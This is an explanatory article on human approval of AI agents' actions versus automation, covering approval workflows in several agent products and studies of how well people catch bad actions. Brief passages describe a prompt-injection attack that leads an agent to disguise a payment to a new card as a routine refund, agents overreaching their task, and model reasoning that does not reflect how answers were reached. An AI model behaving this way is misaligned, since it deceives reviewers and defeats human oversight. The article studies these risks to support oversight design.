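# Human Approval and Full Automation of AI Actions

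## What is the difference between approving an AI's actions and letting it act alone?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. For example, an agent may answer a retailer's customers and pay refunds, or edit a company's code and run commands on its computers. Under human approval, an action does not run until a person accepts it. Full automation removes that step, though other limits on the agent may still apply. Whoever deploys the agent decides which actions need approval and can combine the two, for example by paying small refunds automatically and holding large ones for an employee to approve.

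### Agents, tools and actions

Researchers have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that it still has no accepted definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. This vagueness affects users. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe, some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

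Tools matter most for oversight. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that looks up an order or pays a refund. The model only produces output, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call triggers a tool to run and typically contains the tool's name and the details it needs, such as an order number or an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the call, and each such operation is an action. A company can therefore place a check between the model's request and its execution.

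Somebody usually reads a text answer before anything happens. If a chatbot recommends the wrong refund to an employee, the employee can ignore it. A tool call can take effect without anyone reading it first. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists altered data, deleted files and misallocated resources among the results when an agent's execution drifts from its user's goal. It adds that agents work fast and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

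The line between text and action is not always clear. A chatbot can do damage with words alone if it promises a customer a refund the shop does not offer, because no employee sees the promise before the customer does.

### Before, during and after an action

A company that gives up human approval can still limit an agent in other ways. Denial blocks an action before it runs, either by a fixed rule or by an automated check, in which a separate model judges the proposed action. Rollback restores the earlier state after an action has run. An audit means examining records afterwards to find errors and who or what caused them. Bounded automation is full automation with these three limits.

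A person can approve or deny a tool call after the AI proposes it and before anything changes. Once a single refund starts, there is little a person can do because it finishes almost instantly, but they can still stop a forty-step task between steps. The system must also keep records as it acts. When it changes a delivery address, for example, it must save the old address so that the change can be rolled back, and log the change so that it can be audited.

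Audit and rollback happen after the AI acts. The audit often comes first, since somebody has to notice an error before anyone can reverse it, and a delay can matter a great deal. For example, a retailer can restore a delivery address without loss only until the parcel leaves the warehouse. If money has already been paid out, the retailer needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as charging back a mistaken refund.

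### A retailer with 5,000 actions a day

A hypothetical online retailer has an AI support agent that carries out 5,000 actions a day that change something. It pays refunds, changes delivery addresses and changes the email addresses on customer accounts. We assume that 2% of the refunds are wrong and that 1 action in 1,000 is a serious error. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

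A wrong refund might be for the wrong amount or for an order that did not qualify. A serious error does large or lasting harm. For example, the agent might change an account's email address at the request of an impostor, who can then reset the password and take over the account. At the assumed rates, 20 of every 1,000 refunds are wrong, and the agent makes five serious errors a day, or about 1,800 a year.

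Any check on those errors has a catch rate, the share of bad actions it stops, and a false block rate, the share of harmless actions it stops. Suppose the retailer adds a check with a catch rate of 60% and a false block rate of 1%. If every action other than a serious error counts as harmless, the check stops three of the day's five serious errors and about 50 of the 4,995 harmless actions. It stops more harmless actions than errors because serious errors are rare, and this happens whether the check is a person or a piece of software.

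For example, a customer writes to a retailer that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The table shows four ways the retailer can handle the refund request, both when the agent enters the correct amount and when it enters $600 by mistake.

| Set-up | The $60 refund | The mistaken $600 refund |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and staff act | The agent writes a recommendation and a reply. An employee opens the payment system and pays. | The employee may notice the amount while entering it, or may copy it. |
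| The AI acts after approval | The agent submits the refund, which waits. A reviewer accepts it and the software pays. | The reviewer sees $600 and can reject it. |
| The AI acts within limits | The software tests the refund against the retailer's rules, pays at once and keeps a record for audit. | A rule against automatic refunds over $100 blocks the payment, and the case goes to an employee. |
| The AI acts without limits | The software pays at once. | The customer receives $600. |

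The reviewer in the table is the person who accepts or rejects a proposed action, though "reviewer" can also mean someone who checks the action afterwards. Passing a blocked case to an employee is called an escalation.

A fixed $100 limit catches a $600 mistake, but it can miss a smaller one. If the agent had entered $90, the refund would have gone through and the error would have remained until an audit found it, while an attentive reviewer could have compared the amount with the price of the lamp. If the lamp was never broken, the refund would be for the right amount and pass every rule, and a reviewer would need evidence from outside the refund request to notice the problem. With no limits, the retailer might learn of an overpayment only from its accounts, because the customer has little reason to complain.

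An AI that only drafts does not need a refund tool. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's "agency", its capacity to carry out an intended action, from its "autonomy", the extent to which developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. Having few tools reduces an agent's agency. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do little harm, while a highly capable agent with many tools may still have low autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. A company can therefore choose to keep requiring approval even as models become more capable.

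Requiring approval also changes who is responsible for a decision. *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, teaching material from Aalto University, distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. It gives the example of a support assistant that can create tickets. If the program creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, the system has in effect made an operational decision, whereas the operator makes that decision if the program prints a draft and asks for confirmation.

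### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion of these arrangements mostly describes a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", where the loop is the process that leads to a decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the expression to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

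The three-way version is familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) calls a weapon human-in-the-loop if it needs a person's order before it can pick a target and attack. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both with nobody involved. At the retailer, a reviewer who must accept each refund is in the loop. An employee who watches refunds and can halt them is on the loop, and if nobody watches, people are out of the loop.

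These definitions depend on which process the loop covers. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Department of Defense to drop the phrases, uses adaptive cruise control as an example. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance. DiNapoli also complains that the phrases set no threshold for how much a person must contribute. Human Rights Watch (2013) had already encountered this problem. Its briefing paper counted some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

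AI researchers use the words just as freely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, contrasts agents that work alone "for hours, days" with chatbots, where "the human is in the loop", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. The human in that contrast is conversing with the system, not reviewing payments with the power to reject them. The manager who wrote the retailer's $100 rule has never looked at a refund since, and is in the loop only if the loop includes setting the rules as well as deciding each refund.

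A more useful description states which actions wait for approval, who approves them and what happens if that person does nothing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) partly takes this approach in its framework for AI agents. It keeps the phrase "human-in-the-loop" but asks companies to adapt it by defining checkpoints that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and by regularly auditing the human oversight.

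### Levels of automation, and what silence means

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out a finer scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects one, but the person can still ignore it. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person in time to stop the action, and goes ahead unless they do. At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

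Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when a person doesn't respond. If the retailer's reviewer goes to lunch, a level 5 refund waits for approval, while a level 6 refund goes out.

The scale doesn't fully describe the retailer's set-ups, though. Its levels depend on who chooses an action and who is told about it, and none of them accounts for a limit on what the computer may do. An agent that can refund at most $100 and one that can refund any sum are both at level 7 or above, depending on how they report.

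Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the 1978 scale in 2000. They pointed out that designers can automate gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out to different degrees. The retailer might let its agent fetch the order and assess the claim without supervision, and require human approval only for moving money. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places the original scale and this revision at the start of a tradition that includes the levels of driving automation. It adopts five levels for AI agents from Feng and colleagues.

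Those five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. With an approver, the agent acts by itself and turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a sign-off. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

This scheme is hard to apply to customer support. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. Customers can't reasonably approve their own refunds, so an employee has to, and that employee may not have taken part in the conversation. Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what the system can do, see its actions, control its behavior and intervene in time. An approval button gives the employee a chance to intervene, but whether they know enough to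 use it depends on what else is on the screen.

### Consent and exception in the cockpit

The same choice arises in aircraft automation, where the operators are trained pilots. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of NASA guidelines, distinguishes management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation works toward goals by itself but needs the pilot's agreement before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. For example, the Airbus A320 would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it, and Billings knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects.

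Billings also describes autonomous operation, which requires no attention from the pilot and could limit what the pilot did. The A320's flight computers held the bank angle within set values, and a pilot could exceed them only by turning off parts of the flight control computer systems or by flying below the values at which the protection cut off. The MD-11, a McDonnell Douglas airliner, had comparable protections that a pilot could override by pushing harder on the controls. A retailer that sets a refund limit must likewise decide whether its own staff may exceed it.

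*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found a strong preference for management by consent. Control was the most common reason they gave. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. These are stated preferences, which are weaker evidence than a record of how safely the pilots flew. The three conditions fit most small refunds fairly well. They are a poor fit for a change of account email address, because a delay does the customer little harm and a mistake can lose them the account.

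Billings favored consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do, but he warned that the consent must be informed and that designers still had to learn how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. He was concerned about crews who would consent at a handful of points in a flight, whereas a retailer that required consent for every action would ask its reviewers for it 5,000 times a day.

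## How does an approval step work?

A retailer that requires approval only for larger refunds needs software that can pause a refund, wait for an answer and then act on it. Suppose an employee must approve refunds over $100. A customer writes that a $400 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank, and the AI agent decides to refund it.

### The path of a $400 refund

The agent looks up the order and produces a tool call with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. Before running the call, the software applies a rule to determine whether it needs approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, describes two kinds of rule. A developer can require approval for every call to a tool, or attach a function that checks whether each call needs it. OpenAI's example of the first kind is a support agent that can propose to cancel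 an order but has to pause until a person approves. The retailer needs the second kind because its small refunds don't need approval.

Ordinary code should do this sorting. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request. A customer's message could lead such a model to rate the refund as low-risk, but it wouldn't affect a line of code that only compares 400 with 100.

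The software then pauses the agent and saves its state, including the pending call. OpenAI's kit can turn that state into text that can be stored in a database, so the retailer doesn't have to keep a program running until the reviewer decides. The text also contains any data the retailer's application gave the agent, and OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, a paused run returns the pending calls and the saved state instead of a final answer, so the retailer has to send the customer its own message explaining the delay.

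The reviewer now sees the request. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the manual for another agent-building kit, lists four possible replies: approve, edit, reject and respond. The reviewer might approve the $400, edit it to $350 because the customer is keeping an accessory, or reject it and send the agent a reason. LangChain warns that a large edit may cause the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool more than once.

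"Respond" is for tools that ask a person a question, and the software passes the answer to the model as a successful result. If a reviewer used it to refuse a refund by typing "not covered by our policy", the agent's record would show that the refund call succeeded, and the agent might tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Someone may refund the order while the request awaits review, so the software should check for an earlier refund after the reviewer accepts. This check belongs in the refund tool, not in the approval rule, because LangChain's software applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, the software runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. For example, if the rule reads the $100 limit from a settings page and a manager raises it to $500 during the wait, a rejected refund between those amounts would still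 go out. LangChain therefore tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

The refund must also run only once, and LangChain documents a case in which it might run twice. If a reviewer submits answers to several requests together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the other requests can run while those requests still appear as pending. Answering them again runs the tools a second time, and the customer gets $800. A common protection is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment system refuse a second payment with the same number.

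Finally, the software logs the decision. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the reply, the operation, the decision and any escalation. In AWS's design, the reviewer clicks a button in an approval application, which holds the credentials that release the payment. The workflow's history may show only that the application sent a response, so the application has to record who decided and why.

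### How much one approval covers

The reviewer in this example approved one refund. Asking for approval of each action shows the reviewer its exact details, but people tend to stop reading requests that arrive too often, so most systems also offer approvals that cover more than one action.

A broader option is to approve a plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent studies the code and writes a plan, and in most sessions it can't edit the code until the user accepts. When accepting, the user can choose to review each edit by hand or let a second model review the agent's actions. A plan helps the user judge whether the steps make sense together, which is hard to do from one request at a time. But it may lack details that the agent hasn't found yet. If the retailer's agent plans to refund the coffee machine and cancel its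 extended warranty, the reviewer may have to accept the plan before anyone knows how much the warranty refund will be.

An approval can also cover more than one action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. OpenAI's kit for building agents has a similar option that approves every use of a tool for the rest of the run. An employee who chose it for the $400 refund would also approve any later refund in that run, whatever the amount.

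A standing rule lasts longer still, and AWS points out that it moves human judgment from the time of the action to the time someone grants the permission. AWS advises companies to limit each grant to a specific command, resource or pattern of details, and to make it easy to revoke. A grant for "refunds up to $100, to the original card, within 30 days of delivery" would be specific enough. A grant for all refunds would be too broad, and AWS says companies should never issue grants like that because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

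People can easily grant an agent more permissions than they intended. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that "always allow" buttons silently expand what an agent may do, and that existing products have no principled way to shrink those permissions again. In ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't offer the button to members of workspaces that an employer manages, or for actions that need an additional safety review (OpenAI, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*).

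### Who approves, and what they see

A customer, an employee or two employees could approve the refund, and each arrangement can catch different errors. The customer knows what they asked for, so they can notice a wrong delivery address, but they are poorly placed to decide whether the retailer owes them $400. An employee can check the claim against the order and the refund policy. Adding a second employee doubles the work but protects the retailer from a careless or dishonest first one, as long as the two employees look at the evidence separately.

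Asking the customer to confirm in the chat also gives no protection against an impostor, who will confirm their own request to change an account's email address. AWS's stricter options include "out-of-band" approval, which means approval through a separate channel. The retailer could send the approval request to the old email address, which the impostor may not control.

The reviewer also needs to understand what they are approving. The sample prompt in OpenAI's guide shows the names of the agent and the tool, along with the exact details of the call. For the coffee machine, those details might be an order number and the figure 40000, since payment software often counts in cents. The request is easier to judge if the reviewer can see that $400 will go to the card that paid for the order, and that the customer has had no earlier refund. AWS considers it a design mistake to show only the proposed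 action, because this turns review into a formality. It wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, with the main factors highlighted.

In coding, a command can hide its effect. It may delete everything in a folder but refer to the folder only by a variable, a label that stands for the real name. Claude Code's automated check blocks a forced deletion of this kind if it can't tell which folder the variable stands for, and a person reading the command would have the same difficulty. A description of the effect may be wrong, because software has to work it out. The retailer can therefore show the effect in plain language with the exact call underneath.

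### When nobody answers

If the reviewer doesn't respond, the software can wait, refuse or go ahead. LangChain's software waits, and the tool doesn't run in the meantime. AWS considers it a mistake to set no time limit on an approval step, because the agent can stall indefinitely. It recommends passing an overdue request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. When Claude Code runs unattended with its default settings, it refuses any tool call that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

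Waiting and refusing both keep the $400 in the retailer's account but annoy the customer. For some actions, though, doing nothing is riskier than acting. Suppose the agent wants to hold back a parcel because the buyer seems to have used a stolen card. If the hold needs approval and nobody answers, the parcel ships. The retailer might reasonably let the hold go ahead without an answer, since an employee can release the parcel later.

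### Approvals that don't protect

An approval can be out of date by the time the software uses it. *Human in the loop*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes sample code for expense claims. The code checks that the amount is valid, waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the claim without rechecking the facts. That may be fine for a teaching example, but a retailer that used the same pattern for refunds could pay a customer twice. For example, the software might request approval for a $400 refund on Monday, the customer's bank might reverse the charge on Wednesday, and a reviewer who still sees Monday's information might approve the refund on Friday. The retailer can prevent this by letting approvals expire and by checking the order again just before payment.

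The agent's software can also change during the wait. OpenAI advises developers who expect long delays to store a version number with the paused run, so that the run resumes under the version that produced the request.

An approval may also cover more than the reviewer saw. *Codex CLI Approval Framework* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this flaw in earlier versions of Codex. When the agent ran several commands together, a user who approved one also approved all the later ones. Approving a package installation could therefore also approve a deletion that came after it. Since version 0.104.0, each command has its own approval ID.

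LangChain's default mode still matches answers to requests by their order in a list. If the retailer's approval page sorted refunds by amount and sent the answers back in that order, approving a $140 refund could release the $400 one. For new agents, LangChain recommends a mode in which each answer includes the ID of its request, and it plans to make that mode the default.

In Claude Code's automatic mode, a user can clear certain blocked actions by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission must be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, because the user hasn't named the branch. The permission normally covers one action. The retailer could limit its approvals in the same way by storing the order, amount and receiving card with each one, and having the refund tool reject any call that doesn't match them.

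Even an approval for exactly the right call can fail if the reviewer relies on a summary written by the agent under review. A customer's message might contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, that lead the agent to describe a $400 payment to a new card as a routine refund for a damaged item. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite Google DeepMind work on possible attacks of this kind, which would use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' tendency to trust automated output. A summary can also mislead the reviewer without an attack, since a model that misreads an order will probably repeat the error in its summary.

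The agent's reasoning, which AWS suggests showing, is weaker evidence here than the order record and the customer's photo of the cracked tank, because the agent wrote it. Bengio and colleagues also cite Anthropic research in which models' written reasoning didn't always reflect how they had reached their answers. The retailer's software can build the screen from the order record, the photo and the call itself, and label the agent's explanation as the agent's.

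### How current products differ

Bengio and colleagues conclude that people can't approve every action in long chains of work, and recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Their report accompanies the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and governments. They note that Singapore's IMDA wants approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behavior, and at limits the user has set. Developers should build a way to pause an agent, and the company that deploys it should choose when to use it. Approval requirements can loosen as an agent proves reliable.

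According to the report, approval steps in products from OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain work in a similar way. The agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information and continues only after an explicit decision is recorded. The products differ more than this description suggests, and some have changed.

The report describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf. Operator asked for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists the same three safeguards for a later product, ChatGPT's agent mode. Spur, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI has since retired agent mode and replaced it with ChatGPT Work, which launched in July 2026.

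In the new product, ChatGPT still asks for confirmation in the chat before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user, such as bookings and payments, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting and doesn't replace these confirmations. Some limits on tasks also remain, since ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action in a connected app without offering a choice. The cloud browser instructions don't mention watch mode. Users don't have to supervise a task, which can continue after they close their computer and pauses when their input is needed.

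Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two approval features. With user confirmation, the agent pauses before running a particular function, and the application shows the user the function's name and details and asks them to approve or reject it. With return of control, the agent hands the whole call back to the application. This doesn't necessarily involve a person, although Bengio and colleagues describe both features as forms of human validation. According to AWS, the application can ask a user, run its own checks, change the details or reject the call. Return of control also applies to every action in a group, so a retailer that wanted it only for refunds would have to put refunds in a separate group.

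Coding agents combine approval with limits on what they can access. Codex has one setting for where it can write and whether it can use the network, and another for when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard configuration in which Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside the project folder, but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Requests go to the user by default, though the user can have a model review eligible ones instead. Codex always requires approval for a connected tool labeled destructive, but this protects the user only if the tool's developer labeled it correctly.

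In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves most file edits, commands and network requests. In recent versions, new terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions and the user no longer sees most routine requests. When Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a task, and they found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode comes close to relying on a model alone, but users can still set fixed rules, and some actions still prompt them for approval.

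Other companies' agents still ask for approval more often. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* says that its Work agent stops for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system.

| Product and setting | What waits for a decision | Who decides | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Actions that are hard to reverse or commit the user | The user | The task stays paused |
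| Bedrock, user confirmation | Functions that the developer selects | The application's user | The developer's application handles it |
| Bedrock, return of control | Every action in a chosen group | The application, which may ask a person | The developer's application handles it |
| Codex with automatic review | Eligible requests to go beyond the agent's limits | A reviewing model | The action doesn't run |
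| Claude Code, Manual mode | Most edits, commands and network requests | The user | Unattended runs refuse the action |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Actions that fixed rules don't settle | Usually a second model | The action doesn't run |

Most of these designs rely on the person who gave the agent its task to approve its actions. That works for a developer but not for a customer requesting a refund. AWS recommends a different tool, Step Functions, for cases with a separate reviewer. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the waiting refund. The approval application shows the request to an employee and returns the token with the employee's decision. If no reply comes in time, the workflow can send the request to someone else.

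## How often do people catch a bad action?

Researchers have tested people who oversee AI agents by giving them faulty actions or results to find. The share people caught ranged across studies from about one in seven to two in three. They did worst with approval prompts, where a bad request appears among many harmless ones, and better when they had several minutes to examine finished work. Nearly all of this research concerns coding and web browsing, and no study covered employees reviewing refunds.

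### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

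People stopped dangerous commands in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The automated check behind Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate how quickly people tire. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth, so some of the gap could come from differences between careful and hasty testers.

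If the online retailer's reviewers performed like these testers, they would stop, on average, fewer than one of its five daily serious errors. The automated check would stop four or five if its rate held. A reviewer who handles a few hundred refunds a day would reach the fiftieth request well before midday.

### Adding a person to an automated check

If people and software make different mistakes, each can catch some that the other misses. Anthropic reports that the software check stopped 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped 6 that the check allowed.

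| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| The check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point, while adding the check to a person raises it by 76 points.

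People were worse at catching the commands that the check missed, which is where their review was most needed. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check stopped, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If the two had failed independently, people would have stopped about 16 of those 116. They may have stopped fewer because some dangerous commands look ordinary to both people and models.

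The retailer could instead send an employee only the actions that the check blocks. The employee could then release harmless refunds, but wouldn't catch any bad actions that the check missed and might approve some that it had blocked. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check stopped. They weren't told that the check had objected. A warning would presumably make people more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

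A smaller study comes closer to testing it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. In one set-up, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task, so those seven could go ahead only if the participant approved them.

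Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the study's 113 participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than having them review every action or only the actions the model escalated. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a person may welcome help they didn't ask for. But an escalation protects the company only if the person who receives it is willing to refuse.

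### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. It also chose the commands and the test environment. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest design flaw to explain, but a different choice of commands could change both numbers.

The testers were paid to finish a session and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a prompt than developers whose own files are at stake. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

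The experiment also tested only one kind of decision, whether to run a clearly dangerous command during a coding task. The retailer's catch rate could be higher than 13.6%, because comparing a refund amount with an order takes less technical knowledge, or lower, because a $90 refund for a $60 lamp may be harder to notice than a dangerous command.

Anthropic doesn't report a false block rate for the testers or the check in this experiment. Without one, a high catch rate doesn't show that a check is useful, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the bad ones.

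Anthropic's comparison is with an ordinary user. Cat Wu, who works at the company, told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison in the month before the article appeared that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer." Trained employees who see ten requests a day are a different kind of reviewer, and the experiment didn't include any. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

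### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is harmless. At the retailer, where 1 action in 1,000 is a serious error, a perfect reviewer looking only for serious errors would approve 99.9% of requests. A perfect reviewer checking refunds, 2% of which are wrong, would approve 98% of them. Someone who never read anything would approve 100%. These rates are too close to distinguish good review from no review. The planted commands are much better evidence, because every approval of one was a mistake.

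Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. So they are willing to refuse when they have something to judge. But they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a requirement. The difference is consistent with both fatigue and plans needing changes more often than single commands do. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a decision about the direction of the work than with one of its many steps.

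Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

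In the same survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Focusing on requests that look risky is reasonable when attention is limited, but it fails when a bad request looks routine. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and they may have overstated how careful they were. Some 70% said they gave permissions close attention, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate, even though that rate came from testing different people.

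Fatigue can also lead people to remove the approval step. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode, which has no approval step where a person could catch a bad action.

Psychologists described much of this long before AI agents existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation." Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. Later research found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely (complacency) and may accept its recommendations instead of looking for other evidence (automation bias). Security researchers found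 a similar effect with computer warnings, which people notice less the more often they see them.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

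Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, unlike the experiment, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. For example, if people ran the same number of sessions in each mode and 20 in each contained serious harm, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's article doesn't include the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

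Users also choose their mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be working on riskier systems. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much auto mode reduces serious, unrequested harm, but it does show that such harm gets past human approval in practice.

### Checking finished work

People usually give a permission prompt a few seconds of attention. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch errors when they have more time and the finished work in front of them. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python programming, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed the supplied tests for another, and contained a silent defect, an error that the tests didn't detect, for the third. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered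 only basic functionality.

The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which results were available. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, which resembled a retailer's accounting, the agent's code had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the correct balance is zero.

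Participants checked the agent's work beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 cases, understood it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other cases without this kind of targeted testing. The most common problem was therefore choosing what to check. For example, a refund reviewer might carefully confirm that the order number exists but never compare the refund amount with the price.

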